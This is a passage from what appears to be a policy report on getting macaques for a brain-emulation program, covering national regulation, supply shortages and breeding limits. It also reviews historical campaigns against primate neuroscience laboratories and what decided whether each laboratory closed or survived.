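On July 3, 2025, the Dutch lower house voted 76 to 74 to redirect the money in steps to research without animals, leaving nothing for monkey experiments by 2030. According to EARA's *Case study government funding for non-human primate research in the Netherlands*, the Party for the Animals and the far-right Party for Freedom proposed the change, and the house voted without a debate. The Senate could only accept or reject the whole budget, and accepted it in October. The Transmitter's *Nonhuman primate research to lose federal funding at major European facility* cites a survey in which 87% of 227 Dutch researchers, and 99% of 80 neuroscientists, said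 that areas of their work required monkeys. BPRC did not object to the goal, but its *Indispensable link in research chain* argued that five years was far too short to develop alternatives for some complex diseases.

The government had already collapsed by then, and the country elected a new parliament the day after the budget passed. *Dutch primate center awaits October animal research debate* (Schenkman, 2026) reports that the center lobbied hard and that the new house reversed the phase-out in March 2026. The Senate confirmed the reversal on June 30.

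Three days later, education minister Rianne Letschert explained the new policy in *Toekomst van onderzoek met apen in Nederland* (Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap, 2026). The center may carry out at most 120 to 150 monkey procedures a year. It must also raise the share of its subsidy spent on alternatives from 17% to 30% by 2030, when an independent study will reassess whether the country can use fewer monkeys.

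Parliament debated animal experiments on October 15, 2026, without ending the reprieve. Hart van Nederland's *Apenproeven onder vuur* (2026) quotes Letschert as saying it was still "too early" to stop. The outlet's poll found that 59% of Dutch people would allow monkey experiments only if there was no good alternative, while 29% wanted a complete ban. Two weeks later, *Motie van het lid Kostić over een strategie opstellen* (Kostić, 2026) asked the government for a strategy for a society without animal experiments, with a timetable, by early 2027. The motion did not repeat the 2025 attempt, led by Ines Kostić, to redirect the center's money. The Senate's education committee also asked about the July policy, and in November Letschert sent the lower house a copy of her answers, *Afschrift brief aan de Eerste Kamer betreffende mijn reactie op vragen* (Letschert, 2026).

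The center's director, Merel Langelaar, told Schenkman that it was "completely dependent on the politics and elections". A study that finished before 2030 would probably be safe, but a program lasting decades could not rely on the center.

The limit on procedures is a more immediate problem. If each monkey counts as one procedure, the validation study would use 11% to 13% of a year's allowance. The middle estimate of 88 monkeys would use more than half of a year's allowance. The high estimate of 816, spread over five years, would exceed the annual limit even if the center did no other procedures.

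The center is also poorly suited to emulation research. Letschert defends its work as necessary for fighting life-threatening diseases and infectious outbreaks. A 2025 committee report hosted by Maastricht University notes that Dutch law permits research for other purposes too, but that the government could use the center's funding to restrict it to these ones without breaking the Directive. A university laboratory would have more freedom to do basic research, but it would still need monkeys. Dutch research institutions have agreed not to buy monkeys from dealers, and to do such work preferably at the center or with its animals.

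According to *Vragen van het lid Kostić* (Kostić and Erkens, 2026), a dealer called Hartelust keeps about 1,000 monkeys in a warehouse in Tilburg and plans to expand. That is as many as the center has, but a program that bought them for a Dutch university would be asking the university to abandon the agreement.

### Germany and Britain

The German Primate Center in Göttingen is the only other scientific primate center in the EU with its own breeding colony. Its director, Stefan Treue, told Schenkman that German politicians firmly support responsible monkey research and that the situation in France is similar. Treue has an obvious interest in saying so, but Debby Weijers, who directs a Dutch group that campaigned for the phase-out, also sees no political will in Europe to end research on monkeys.

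Jarrod Bailey of the Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine, an American group that opposes animal experiments, disagrees. He expects Europe to follow the United States in moving away from them. He may be right in the long run, but a validation study takes only a few years.

The Bremen case shows that a local government can still cause years of trouble, so a program should choose a German state whose authority has recently approved similar work. Göttingen is an obvious place to ask first.

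Britain regulates animal experiments under the Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986. The laboratory, the project and each person who carries out procedures need a license. The Home Office weighs harm against benefit before it licenses a project, and it can consult the Animals in Science Committee, an independent advisory body, on difficult cases, which would probably include an application involving brain emulation.

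Britain rewrote the Act in 2012 to match the Directive and has kept most of those rules since leaving the EU. Basic research on monkeys therefore remains legal there, but as in the EU, AI safety is not a permitted purpose. Britain could explicitly authorize animal experiments for AI safety sooner than an EU member state could, because the British parliament can add a purpose by itself, whereas a member state would have to persuade the others to amend the Directive.

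In November 2025, however, the British government published a strategy for replacing animals in science. It aims to cut the use of dogs and monkeys in certain drug tests by at least 35% by 2030, but sets no end date for basic research. Schenkman reports that the Animals in Science Committee is working to set up a government committee on alternatives. These plans mainly affect drug companies, which use most of Britain's monkeys. They could leave a few more monkeys for neuroscience, but a government that had promised to reduce monkey use would be reluctant to announce a large new monkey project.

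### The United States

American law is much less restrictive than EU law about the purpose of an experiment. The main federal law, the Animal Welfare Act, covers monkeys but does not limit experiments to a list of permitted purposes. A committee at the researchers' own institution reviews each project, and no government authority has to approve it. A program could openly give AI safety as its purpose, whereas an EU application that did so would be rejected.

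The risk comes from the people now running federal health policy. The Transmitter's *Two primate centers drop 'primate' from their name* (2026) lists the changes. In April 2025, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced that it would reduce animal use in the research it funds, and in July it stopped issuing funding calls exclusively for animal models. In December, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said he wanted to "completely" end imports of monkeys for research.

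In November 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told its staff to end all monkey research. Scientific American's *CDC to End Monkey Research Program* reports that the order affected studies with about 200 macaques in Atlanta, mainly on infectious diseases such as HIV and hepatitis. Nancy Haigwood, a former director of the Oregon primate center, called the CDC's work a very small part of American monkey research. Another scientist feared that experiments would be stopped partway through. A sudden stop would hurt a neuroscience program more, since its monkeys might have trained for a year and already have implants.

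The seven national primate centers matter more because they breed monkeys and sell them to other universities. In February 2026, Oregon Health & Science University began negotiating with the NIH over turning its center into an animal sanctuary. The center is therefore a poor partner for a five-year project, even if the negotiations fail.

Other centers have changed their names. Tulane's replaced "Primate" with "Biomedical" in October 2025, and Washington's did the same in February 2026. By July, the California and Emory centers had also dropped "Primate" from their websites. Deborah Fuller, who directs the Washington center, said the new name described its work better, but she also said reviewers seemed to be judging grant applications by single words. Christopher Fetsch, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins, called the changes "a desperate attempt to avoid the fate of the Oregon center" and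 did not expect them to succeed.

Private money would protect a program from most changes in NIH grants, but the program might still depend on buildings, veterinarians and breeding colonies that the NIH helps to pay for. The Transmitter's *U.S. national primate research centers face an uncertain future* (2026) describes the centers' funding as flat, so one of them might welcome a large private contract. The contract should pay for the monkeys' care if federal support ends.

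### China

ChinaTalk's *The Monkey Supply Chain* cites an estimate that China had 200,000 to 230,000 captive laboratory macaques at the end of 2024, about 90% of them cynomolgus. The other 10%, mostly rhesus macaques, would be at least 20,000 animals. China issued 430 licenses for producing or using these monkeys between 2020 and 2024.

The government has put about 5 billion yuan (roughly $700 million) into a national brain project that includes monkeys. Companies are investing too. The drug-services group WuXi became the country's largest monkey breeder by buying another company for 804 million yuan.

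Foreign scientists have also moved to China. The best known, Nikos Logothetis, left Germany after a campaign against his laboratory and went to Shanghai to help run a new primate center with Mu-ming Poo, who chairs the primate brain mapping consortium. An emulation program would therefore have an obvious group to approach.

Chinese institutions review animal experiments through their own ethics committees, and unlike the Directive, national law does not limit monkey research to a short list of purposes. Approval would probably be quicker than in Europe, and a refusal much less likely to end up in court.

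But Chinese drug companies need so many monkeys that prices have risen sharply in China too, and ChinaTalk describes accusations that firms are hoarding them. A foreign program would compete for monkeys with an industry that the Chinese government wants to expand.

### Why monkeys are scarce

The United States has twice lost its main foreign supplier of research monkeys. India provided most of its monkeys until 1978, when the Indian government banned exports of rhesus macaques. China took over. According to ChinaTalk, it provided 62.8% of the laboratory monkeys that the United States imported in 2018 and 48.5% in 2019, although China Daily puts the 2019 share above 60%. In January 2020, China banned trade in wildlife because of the coronavirus, and its share fell to zero. It has stayed there, probably because Chinese companies want to keep the monkeys for their own use.

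The price of a monkey for American buyers soon rose from a few thousand dollars to $20,000 or more. ChinaTalk, citing the US Food and Drug Administration, reports recent prices as high as $50,000.

The National Academies documented the effects in a 2023 report, which found that 64% of the NIH-supported researchers surveyed had trouble obtaining monkeys. The federally supported centers bred only about 5,000 monkeys in fiscal 2021, including over 4,000 rhesus macaques but very few cynomolgus macaques. According to ChinaTalk, the United States still has no central system for tracking how many research monkeys it has or will need.

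American buyers turned to Cambodia, Vietnam and Mauritius. In 2022, US prosecutors charged Cambodian officials with helping to pass off wild-caught macaques as captive-bred. A jury later acquitted the one official who stood trial, but the case made buyers wary of Cambodian paperwork. False records could hide a monkey's age or an old infection, either of which could distort an emulation program's comparisons between brains. They could also hide that a monkey was caught in the wild, which would break the Directive's rules on where monkeys may come from.

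One solution is to buy the supplier, as Charles River Laboratories, an American drug-testing company, agreed to do in January 2026. It will pay about $510 million for the Cambodian breeder K.F. Cambodia, which had supplied around 30% of the monkeys that one of the company's main units used over two years. The purchase should give Charles River more control over breeding and records, but it doesn't reduce the risk of an American import ban. Kennedy wants a ban, and a bill in Congress, the PRIMATE Act, would prohibit most imports. If either succeeded, drug companies would have to look for monkeys in the United States, and neuroscientists would have to outbid them.

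Breeding more monkeys takes years. A macaque pregnancy lasts about five and a half months and usually produces one infant, and a female takes three to four years to mature. ChinaTalk works through the numbers for a population of 100,000. Half are female, perhaps 40% of those are suitable for breeding, and 70% of the breeding females raise an infant in a given year:

100,000 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 14,000 infants

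Many experiments need monkeys aged three to five years, so most of those infants would not be usable for several years. Researchers have tried to speed up breeding by changing the lighting and other conditions, with only modest results.

### An order for 300 macaques

Suppose the program decides in its first year to obtain 300 rhesus macaques, aged about four, in its second. The validation study needs only 16, so an order of 300 would be the start of something close to the high estimate. The monkeys would already have to be two or three years old when the program began.

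If the program founded its own colony, buying the females and letting them settle might take six months. Pregnancy would take almost another six, and the young would need four years to grow up, so the first monkeys would be ready after about five years. Rhesus macaques breed seasonally, so missing a season could add most of another year.

At ChinaTalk's rate of 70%, producing 300 infants in one year would take about 430 breeding females. If only half the young were suitable, producing 300 suitable ones would take about 860. Spending ten times as much would buy more females, but the first infants would still turn four on the same date. The program would also have to buy those females from other breeders, who would then produce fewer monkeys for everyone else.

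The program would therefore have to buy animals that already exist. The table compares the order with possible sources. The figure for the Dutch center comes from applying ChinaTalk's proportions to the center's 1,000 macaques, and is probably a little low because the center manages its colony for breeding.

| Source | Size | 300 monkeys would be |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch center's colony | About 140 young a year | Over two years of births |
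| Rhesus macaques in EU and Norwegian laboratories | 165 first used in 2023 | Nearly two years of use |
| Cynomolgus macaques in the same laboratories | 3,826 first used in 2023 | 8% of a year's use |
| Rhesus macaques from federally supported US breeding | Over 4,000 a year | About 7% of a year's births |
| All monkeys in US laboratories | 60,920 used in fiscal 2025 | 0.5% of a year's use |
| China's captive macaques | 200,000 to 230,000 alive | Less than 0.2% of the stock |

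Europe could not supply 300 rhesus macaques in time. The program might get 300 cynomolgus macaques there if it could import them, but scientists know the rhesus brain better, and switching would make older data less useful. In the United States, the program could probably get either species by paying more than other buyers.

At $20,000 to $50,000 each, 300 monkeys would cost $6 million to $15 million. A program that might spend $1 billion on emulating a mouse could easily outbid a university for them. But this would delay the university's research, and might also delay a laboratory's vaccine tests. The program's opponents would certainly count these delays among its harms, and an ethics committee should too.

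Housing is another limit. The Netherlands Institute for Neuroscience keeps 16 to 20 macaques for its work on vision. Housing 300 would take 15 to 19 groups of that size, all with surgeons, trainers and veterinarians who already had other work. A large American or Chinese center could house them together, but it would have to hire many more people to train all 300 at once. Otherwise, some monkeys would wait a year or two for training.

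A better plan would be to buy monkeys for the validation study first and pay a breeder to reserve a larger group of two-year-olds. If the study showed that the program needed them, they would be nearly the right age. If it didn't, the breeder could sell them to other laboratories. The program would lose the reservation fee but would not have put any monkeys through unnecessary surgery.

Marmosets are the other way to save time. They usually have twins, can give birth twice a year, and reach adulthood in about a year and a half to two years. A colony founded on the program's first day could produce adults in the third year. If each pair raised three young a year, 100 pairs would produce 300 animals a year. Marmosets can't replace macaques in every test, but they may be good enough to check whether rules from mice hold in a primate. A program that expects to need monkeys could start a marmoset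 colony long before it had to choose.

### Moving the work abroad

A European program that could not get approval or animals at home might move its monkey work to China or the United States. Moving would save little time, because approval takes up only about a quarter of the ordinary European timetable, and finding a partner, agreeing on a contract and moving staff could easily take longer than getting approval. The main advantage would be avoiding a refusal followed by years in court.

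A stronger reason to work in China is supply, because the program could use monkeys there that it cannot import. The monkeys would also avoid a long flight, and the program could work alongside the scientists already mapping primate brains there.

The drawback of working in China is dependence on one government. China stopped exporting monkeys almost overnight, for reasons unrelated to the researchers who needed them, and it could stop a foreign project just as suddenly. An emulation program is especially vulnerable because it would probably take place during an AI pause, which would need the cooperation of both the United States and China. If the pause began to collapse, relations between the two would probably be getting worse, and the program could lose its monkeys when it most needed to hurry.

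The US government could cause the same trouble. A European program working in an American primate center would be at risk from an import ban, a change in NIH policy or a decision to convert the center to another use. Splitting the work between two countries would reduce the risk, but the two sites would have to use methods similar enough for their data to be combined, and each would need its own trained animals.

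CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, covers all primates and their tissue, so sending even a preserved macaque brain to a microscope in another country requires permits. A program working abroad should either map the brains there or obtain the permits before it operates on any monkeys. It should also agree in advance that it can copy its data out of the country every day, though a government may still override such an agreement.

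Outside scrutiny would probably be weaker too. The Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science gives this as a reason to keep monkey research in the Netherlands, because Dutch authorities know less about the quality of studies and the welfare of animals outside Europe. It adds that research elsewhere is not necessarily done badly. According to ChinaTalk, the campaign group World Animal Protection gives the United States a C and China a D for protecting research animals. These grades are crude and mostly reflect laws and policies, so a good Chinese center could still treat its monkeys better than a poor European one.

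Poor scrutiny would also damage the science. If a site did not report monkeys that died after surgery or failed to learn the task, the program would overestimate its success rate and order too few animals for the next stage. It might also mistake a few good recordings for a reliable method.

Critics would say that the program had gone abroad to evade the law at home. That criticism would be fair if a European authority had refused the work because the monkeys would suffer too much for what the experiment could reveal, since they would suffer just as much in Shanghai. Moving would be easier to defend if it had refused only because AI safety is missing from the Directive's list of purposes, since the authority would not have judged the experiment too harmful.

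Restrictions at home are a poor excuse for a program to move its monkey experiments to a country with lower standards, because the program chooses where to do its experiments and could decide not to do them. Defenders of monkey research often argue that restrictions push the same experiments to such countries, which is a reason for a government not to ban the work.

The source of funding may determine which experiments a program can do abroad. Projects that use the EU's main research fund must confirm that any work they do outside the EU would have been legal in at least one member state. A private program could apply a stricter rule by having an independent European committee judge every foreign experiment by the Directive's standards, and by not moving any experiment that an authority had refused because of the harm. It would also need the right to send its own veterinarians into the laboratory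 without notice, and it should publish every death and failed operation. If a foreign partner would not accept inspections, the program should look elsewhere, even if no other partner had 300 macaques.

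## How campaigns against primate neuroscience have succeeded and failed

Campaigners have been trying to close particular primate laboratories since 1981. Many have used film, lawsuits, lobbying and objections to building plans, all usually legal. Others have stolen tapes, threatened researchers and set fires. The two kinds of campaign often had the same target, but they were mostly run by different people and had different effects.

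### Silver Spring and Pennsylvania

In May 1981, Alex Pacheco, a student who had just co-founded People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA), wanted to see inside a government-funded laboratory. He chose the one nearest his home, the Institute for Behavioral Research in Silver Spring, Maryland. Pacheco recalls in *The Silver Spring Monkeys* (Animal Rights Library) that the psychologist Edward Taub had no paid work to offer but let him volunteer.

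Taub kept 17 macaques there. In most of them, he had cut the nerves that carry feeling from one or both arms. He then tied up a monkey's good arm to see whether the animal could learn to use the numb one, hoping to find a way to retrain people's limbs after a stroke. Pacheco took photographs at night and brought in veterinarians and scientists to look around. The monkeys lived alone in wire cages less than half a meter wide. Several had bitten off fingers they could not feel, and no veterinarian had seen the monkeys for two years.

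Police raided the laboratory on September 11 while reporters tipped off by PETA watched. Taub said Pacheco had set him up. The caretakers had missed seven days of work while Taub was on vacation, and Pacheco had shown visitors around on three of those days. Their absence could explain much of the dirt, but not the untreated wounds. Monkeys at the NIH that had undergone the same operation did not develop comparable injuries.

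A judge found Taub guilty of denying six monkeys proper veterinary care. On appeal, a jury convicted him over only one, named Nero. The Court of Appeals of Maryland overturned that conviction in *Taub v. State* (1983), holding that the state's cruelty law did not cover research under a federal program, a point nobody had raised at the trial. The court did not rule on how Taub had treated Nero.

By then the experiment was over. The NIH had suspended Taub's grant soon after the raid, although it agreed to fund him again after 67 professional societies defended him. PETA and its allies spent years suing for custody of the monkeys, and lost. In 1990, researchers recorded from the brain of one sick monkey under anesthesia before killing it. An area of cortex 8 to 10 millimeters wide that normally responds to the hand responded to the face instead.

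That result helped overturn the belief that an adult brain cannot reorganize itself. Taub also developed a widely used stroke therapy based partly on this work. Nobody could have cited either benefit when the NIH withdrew its funding. The case turned PETA into a national movement and contributed to a 1985 law requiring American laboratories to have committees that review their animal experiments.

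The second American case began on May 28, 1984, when the Animal Liberation Front, an underground network whose members break into laboratories, stole 60 hours of recordings from the University of Pennsylvania's head injury laboratory. Researchers there used a hydraulic machine to injure baboons' brains to study what happens to people in car crashes, and they filmed the experiments. PETA edited the tapes into a 26-minute film and sent it to journalists and members of Congress. The film showed researchers joking about injured baboons and operating on animals that did not seem to be fully anesthetized.

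The federal official responsible for animal welfare in NIH-funded research thought the film greatly exaggerated the laboratory's faults, but his office still found serious violations, including poor anesthesia and veterinary care. The university and the NIH defended the laboratory for about a year. In July 1985, around a hundred activists occupied NIH offices for four days. The health secretary then suspended the funding, and the laboratory closed. Because the researchers had shot the footage themselves, they could complain about the editing but could hardly claim that campaigners had staged the scenes.

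### Cambridge drops its primate center

British campaigners also targeted the companies that laboratories depended on. In 2000, Shamrock Farm in Sussex, Europe's largest supplier of laboratory monkeys, closed after 15 months of protest.

Their next big target was a center for primate brain research that Cambridge University wanted to build on the edge of the city. Most of the opposition was lawful. A coalition called Stop Primate Experiments at Cambridge held demonstrations, and national groups objected through the planning system. The local council refused permission, partly because the police expected protests that would endanger the public. After a public inquiry, a planning inspector also recommended refusal because the university had not shown that the country needed the center.

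The British Union for the Abolition of Vivisection (BUAV) had meanwhile sent an investigator into Cambridge's existing laboratories. In 2002, it released film of marmosets whose brains researchers had deliberately damaged, and complained that staff had left some of the animals unattended overnight after surgery. A government review largely cleared the university. In 2007, a High Court judge ruled that officials had graded some of the experiments too leniently, but the Court of Appeal overturned that finding the next year.

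In November 2003, the deputy prime minister, John Prescott, overruled the planning inspector and approved the center. Campaigners challenged the decision in court. Two months later, before a court had ruled, the university gave up. The estimated cost had risen from £24 million to £32 million, partly because of security, and the university said it could no longer accept the financial risk. The campaign prevented an expansion, but the university kept doing research on monkeys in its older buildings.

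### Oxford finishes its laboratory

The Cambridge campaigners then moved to Oxford under the name SPEAK. Oxford University was already building a new animal laboratory, mainly for mice but with room for some monkeys, to replace several older facilities. SPEAK held regular, legal demonstrations. Other people damaged a supplier's equipment and sent threatening letters to shareholders in the building contractor's parent company. In July 2004 the contractor withdrew, and construction stopped for 16 months.

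The High Court granted the university an injunction that kept protesters away from the site and from staff but let them demonstrate once a week. In 2005, Parliament made it a crime to threaten or damage companies to disrupt animal research. Building resumed that November with a contractor whose name the university kept secret and workers who covered their faces.

The Animal Liberation Front attacked university property with incendiary devices and declared that anyone connected with the university was a target. In 2009, a jury convicted one of SPEAK's founders of conspiring to commit arson. He won an appeal, but a second jury convicted him in 2010. SPEAK's legal demonstrations were separate from the fires, and most people who joined them did no more than shout.

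The threats also provoked a counter-movement. Laurie Pycroft, a 16-year-old from Swindon, founded Pro-Test in January 2006 to support the laboratory. Students and scientists joined, including Tipu Aziz, who could talk about his patients with Parkinson's disease. The group's first march, on February 25, attracted hundreds of people and outnumbered the opposing demonstration. That May, Prime Minister Tony Blair signed a petition supporting animal research. The laboratory opened in November 2008.

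Work had restarted two months before Pro-Test was founded, so the group probably did not save the building. It may have helped the university keep going by showing that local people would defend the research in public, which few Oxford scientists had dared to do.

### Attacks at the University of California, Los Angeles

Campaigners at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) protested outside researchers' homes as well as on campus. They targeted Dario Ringach, who recorded from the visual cortex of macaques, among others. In June 2006, somebody left a firebomb meant for another UCLA primate researcher on an elderly neighbor's doorstep, but it did not go off. That August, Ringach sent campaigners an email that began "You win", said he had stopped doing animal research, and asked them to leave his family alone.

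The attacks continued. In 2007, activists put a device under an eye surgeon's car, but it failed to explode. They flooded the home of Edythe London, who studied addiction in people and monkeys, and a few months later left a firebomb at her front door. In March 2009, they burned the car of David Jentsch, another addiction researcher.

The university's response had changed by then. In 2008 it sued several activists and groups and obtained an injunction that kept them away from researchers' homes. California and Congress had also passed new laws against threatening or attacking animal researchers. Jentsch founded an American version of Pro-Test, and several hundred people joined its first rally in April 2009, six weeks after the attack on his car. Ringach started speaking out too. In 2010 both men took part in a public debate at UCLA with critics of animal research. Monkey research continued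 at the university, though without Ringach's recordings.

### Nikos Logothetis in Tübingen

The best-documented European case concerns Nikos Logothetis, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen, Germany. An animal caretaker secretly filmed in Logothetis's laboratory for BUAV and a German group, SOKO Tierschutz, and the television program *stern TV* broadcast the footage on September 10, 2014. According to DW's *Animal testing in Germany* (2015), the footage showed rhesus macaques with fluid leaking from head wounds, signs of infection and apparent vomiting, and others restrained so they could not touch their faces.

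The campaigners wanted to end the experiments, not just improve them. Cruelty Free International's (BUAV until 2015) *Monkey experiments at Max Planck Institute, Germany* called it highly speculative to apply the findings to people, and asked supporters to send polite emails to German embassies. A German-language campaign briefing hosted by Ärzte gegen Tierversuche argued that the Directive ruled out the experiments because the monkeys suffered a great deal for little medical progress. SOKO Tierschutz brought around 800 people to a protest in December 2014.

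The Max Planck Society (2014), which runs the institute, replied the day after the broadcast. It said that the film left out context, that a monkey shown after a severe stroke was an absolute exception, and that the caretaker should have called a veterinarian instead of filming. It then asked Stefan Treue, head of the German Primate Center, to inspect the laboratory. Treue found no serious shortcomings or neglect.

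The Society nevertheless agreed to add veterinary capacity, to have staff watch monkeys day and night after surgery, to hire a full-time manager with veterinary qualifications, and to stop using poles to lead monkeys during training. The institute would not apply to do new experiments on primates until those changes were in place. Treue runs a primate center himself and was not a hostile inspector, so the list of changes suggests that the investigation exposed real weaknesses in the animals' care.

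Alongside the lawful protests, Logothetis received letters calling him a "monster" and a "murderer", and other staff received death threats. At the end of April 2015, he announced that he would finish his approved experiments and then work only on rodents. The University of Tübingen's *Solidarity with Neuroscientist Professor Nikos* (2015) reports that more than 2,000 scientists signed a declaration of support in under 48 hours, but he had already made his decision. The institute's last monkey experiments ended in 2017, according to Ärzte gegen Tierversuche.

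Logothetis and the Society disagree about why he stopped. The Max Planck Society (2018) says that stopping was entirely his choice, that it had advised him against it, and that it paid for lawyers and security for him and his family. It also says it could not easily sue the people behind the film, because German law protects undercover filming in the public interest. Logothetis (2018) describes trying for nine months to persuade the Society's leaders to defend the research in public, and says most of his letters went unanswered. Outsiders cannot check these private exchanges. *World renowned neuroscientist and animal researcher, Nikos Logothetis, moves to China* (2020), published by Speaking of Research, a group that defends animal research, says the Society took almost a week to support him, but it overlooks the statement the Society issued the day after the broadcast.

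In February 2018, the Max Planck Society (2018) announced that a court had issued penalty orders against three employees in a criminal case over whether they should have killed three sick monkeys sooner. In Germany, a penalty order is a written punishment, usually a fine, that a court can impose without a trial. It becomes a conviction unless the accused objects, which Logothetis did.

The Society had already suspended his authority over animal experiments. It said his department had failed to separate responsibility for the experiments from responsibility for the animals' welfare. Logothetis replied that the regional authority had approved these arrangements, and that prosecutors had first wanted to drop the case because they saw little or no blame. In a statement published by FENS (2018), two large associations of neuroscientists also objected to his treatment.

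The Max Planck Society's *Statement of the MPG on the discontinuation of proceedings against Nikos Logothetis* (2019) says the court ended the case against Logothetis on December 19, 2018, in return for a payment. The court therefore neither convicted nor acquitted him, though supporters called the outcome a vindication, as in Speaking of Research's *Nikos Logothetis is finally vindicated* (2018). The Society gave him back his full authority and put the institute's animals under a separate facility with its own veterinarian.

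It was too late to keep Nikos Logothetis in Germany. He announced his move to China in January 2020 and took his whole team there in 2021. He now directs a primate brain center, according to *Prof. Nikos Logothetis from Center for Excellence in Brain Science* (Center for Excellence in Brain Science and Intelligence Technology, 2026). When he received a Chinese award, he said it was easier to assemble a multidisciplinary team in China than in the West, so the campaign may not have been his only reason for going.

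### Neuralink

Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain implant company, tested early devices on monkeys at the University of California, Davis, between 2017 and 2020. The Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine based its campaign against the company on veterinary records, which it obtained from the university through public records law and a lawsuit. In February 2022 the committee complained to the US Department of Agriculture, which enforces the Animal Welfare Act, that at least 15 of 23 monkeys had died and that some had suffered infections, seizures and bleeding in the brain.

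Neuralink denied mistreating the animals. It said it had planned some of the deaths to examine tissue and had killed other monkeys because of complications, including several suspected infections around implants and one reaction to a surgical glue. That December, Reuters reported that the company was under federal investigation. It also reported complaints from employees that pressure from Musk to work faster had led to botched experiments, which the company had to repeat on more animals. Reuters counted about 1,500 animals killed since 2018, including sheep, pigs, monkeys and many rodents.

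In 2023, the Department of Agriculture said its inspections had found no breaches apart from one in 2019, when a surgeon used the glue without approval. Neuralink had already reported that incident. The Food and Drug Administration approved a human trial in May 2023, and a paralyzed man received the first implant in January 2024.

The campaign embarrassed Neuralink but didn't stop it. The company had plenty of private money, and by the time the complaint was public it had moved its animals from the university to its own facilities. Soon it could also point to a patient who used the implant every day.

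### The end of chimpanzee research in the United States

American campaigners' biggest victory was ending invasive research on chimpanzees in the United States, the country that used the most chimpanzees in research. Their methods were almost entirely lawful. But neuroscience lost little, because laboratories had used chimpanzees mainly to study hepatitis and other infections.

The campaign to end research on chimpanzees in the United States took more than 20 years. The NIH stopped breeding its chimpanzees in 1995 because it had more than it needed, and each one could live for decades at public expense. In 2000, Congress created a system of sanctuaries for chimpanzees that researchers no longer wanted. Campaigners lobbied for a complete ban, and in 2009 the Humane Society of the United States released undercover footage from a large primate center in Louisiana.

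The turning point came in 2010, when the NIH proposed to move 186 chimpanzees from New Mexico to a research laboratory in Texas. Nobody had experimented on them for about a decade. Jane Goodall and New Mexico's governor were among those who objected. Three US senators asked for an independent review, and the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government, carried it out.

The institute's committee proposed allowing biomedical experiments on chimpanzees only if no other animal or method was suitable, researchers could not ethically do the work on people, and stopping it would seriously slow progress against a life-threatening or debilitating disease. In December 2011 the committee concluded that most of the research did not meet these conditions. It was evenly split over whether developing a hepatitis C vaccine did.

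The NIH accepted the report and in 2013 said it would retire more than 300 chimpanzees and keep 50 in reserve. Then the US Fish and Wildlife Service, responding to a petition from Goodall's institute, the Humane Society and others, classified captive chimpanzees as endangered. From September 2015, anyone who wanted to do invasive research on them needed a permit and had to show that the work would benefit wild chimpanzees. Two months later, the NIH announced that it would retire the last 50 because nobody had asked to use them.

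The NIH was slow to retire its research chimpanzees. In 2019 it decided that those remaining in New Mexico were too frail to travel, and campaigners sued. Prada (2026), in *America's Last NIH Research Chimps Are Retiring*, reports that the NIH agreed in November 2026 to send the last 33 to a sanctuary in Louisiana. The Humane Society, now called Humane World for Animals, celebrated in *Victory*. In *NIH Will Move the Last Chimpanzees Used in Experiments to Sanctuary*, the Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine asks the government to give monkeys the same chance.

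### What went with closure and what went with survival

| Target | Undercover or leaked film or photographs | Official findings | Who backed or dropped the research | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silver Spring | Yes | Poor conditions and veterinary care | NIH suspended the grant | Stopped |
| Pennsylvania | Yes | Serious violations | Government suspended the funding | Stopped |
| Cambridge | Yes, from older laboratories | No national need shown | Government approved, university withdrew | Never built |
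| Oxford | None important | None important | University and government persisted | Built |
| UCLA | None important | None important | University sued activists | Continued, but one researcher quit |
| Tübingen | Yes | Case ended without a verdict | Society and researcher disagree | Stopped |
| Neuralink | Mainly written records | One earlier breach | Owner kept paying | Continued |
| Chimpanzees | Yes | Most research unnecessary | NIH withdrew | Stopped nationwide |

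Film or photographs played a part in all five cases where research stopped or a project was dropped, but in none of the three where the research survived. They mattered most at Pennsylvania, Silver Spring and Tübingen, where the public had probably never heard of the laboratory before seeing the animals. At Cambridge, the film did not show the proposed building, and cost was a more direct cause of the project being dropped.

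A campaign could succeed without a proven breach of the rules, as in Tübingen, where the monkey research ended before a court had ruled on anything. At Silver Spring and Pennsylvania, officials confirmed serious failings, which made it difficult for anyone to keep funding the work. Stronger evidence of wrongdoing would probably have hurt Neuralink, but a single breach that the company had reported itself gave regulators little to act on.

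Independent doubts about the need for the research may be more dangerous to a laboratory than a breach, because better veterinary care cannot resolve them. A planning inspector at Cambridge and a scientific committee on chimpanzees both asked whether the work was necessary, and their answers supported the campaigners' case. None of the surviving laboratories had to overcome a finding like that. Logothetis described his experiments as basic research without "immediate, practical ends." Many scientists would defend such research, but it is much harder to explain on television than the treatment of Aziz's patients.

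Blaming every closure on a weak institution is partly circular, since any institution that gives up looks weak afterwards. Cambridge had held out through a council refusal and a public inquiry before it withdrew. Comparing Tübingen with Bremen is more useful, because Logothetis and Andreas Kreiter did similar experiments in the same country. Logothetis had every permit he needed but lost confidence in his employer. Kreiter, whose laboratory is still working, faced a hostile local government as well as hostile campaigners, but his university fought alongside him. The University of Bremen's *Experiments Involving Macaque Monkeys* presents the final ruling in 2014 as the university's own victory.

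Cambridge and Oxford are also natural to compare, since many of the same campaigners opposed both within two years. An injunction and a new criminal law helped Oxford. But Oxford had also started building, and it needed the space for mice even if it bought no more monkeys. Cambridge had built nothing on the site and would have had to find another £8 million. Any of these differences could explain the different outcomes, and two cases are too few to tell which did.

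Threats had mixed results. They drove away Ringach and Oxford's first contractor and added to the pressure on Logothetis. But they also led to injunctions, new laws and crowds sympathetic to the researchers, and gave universities a reason to talk about crime instead of monkeys. The chimpanzee campaign achieved more than any of the violent ones without giving its opponents a comparable grievance.

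Public support from scientists helped only if it came early. The Max Planck Society's *This must not set a precedent* reports that more than 4,000 scientists signed in support of Logothetis, but this was after he had quit. At UCLA, several hundred people joined Jentsch's rally just six weeks after the attack on his car, while he was still doing his research. Patients spoke up less often, but Aziz's patients and Neuralink's first user probably did more than any petition to show what the research was for.

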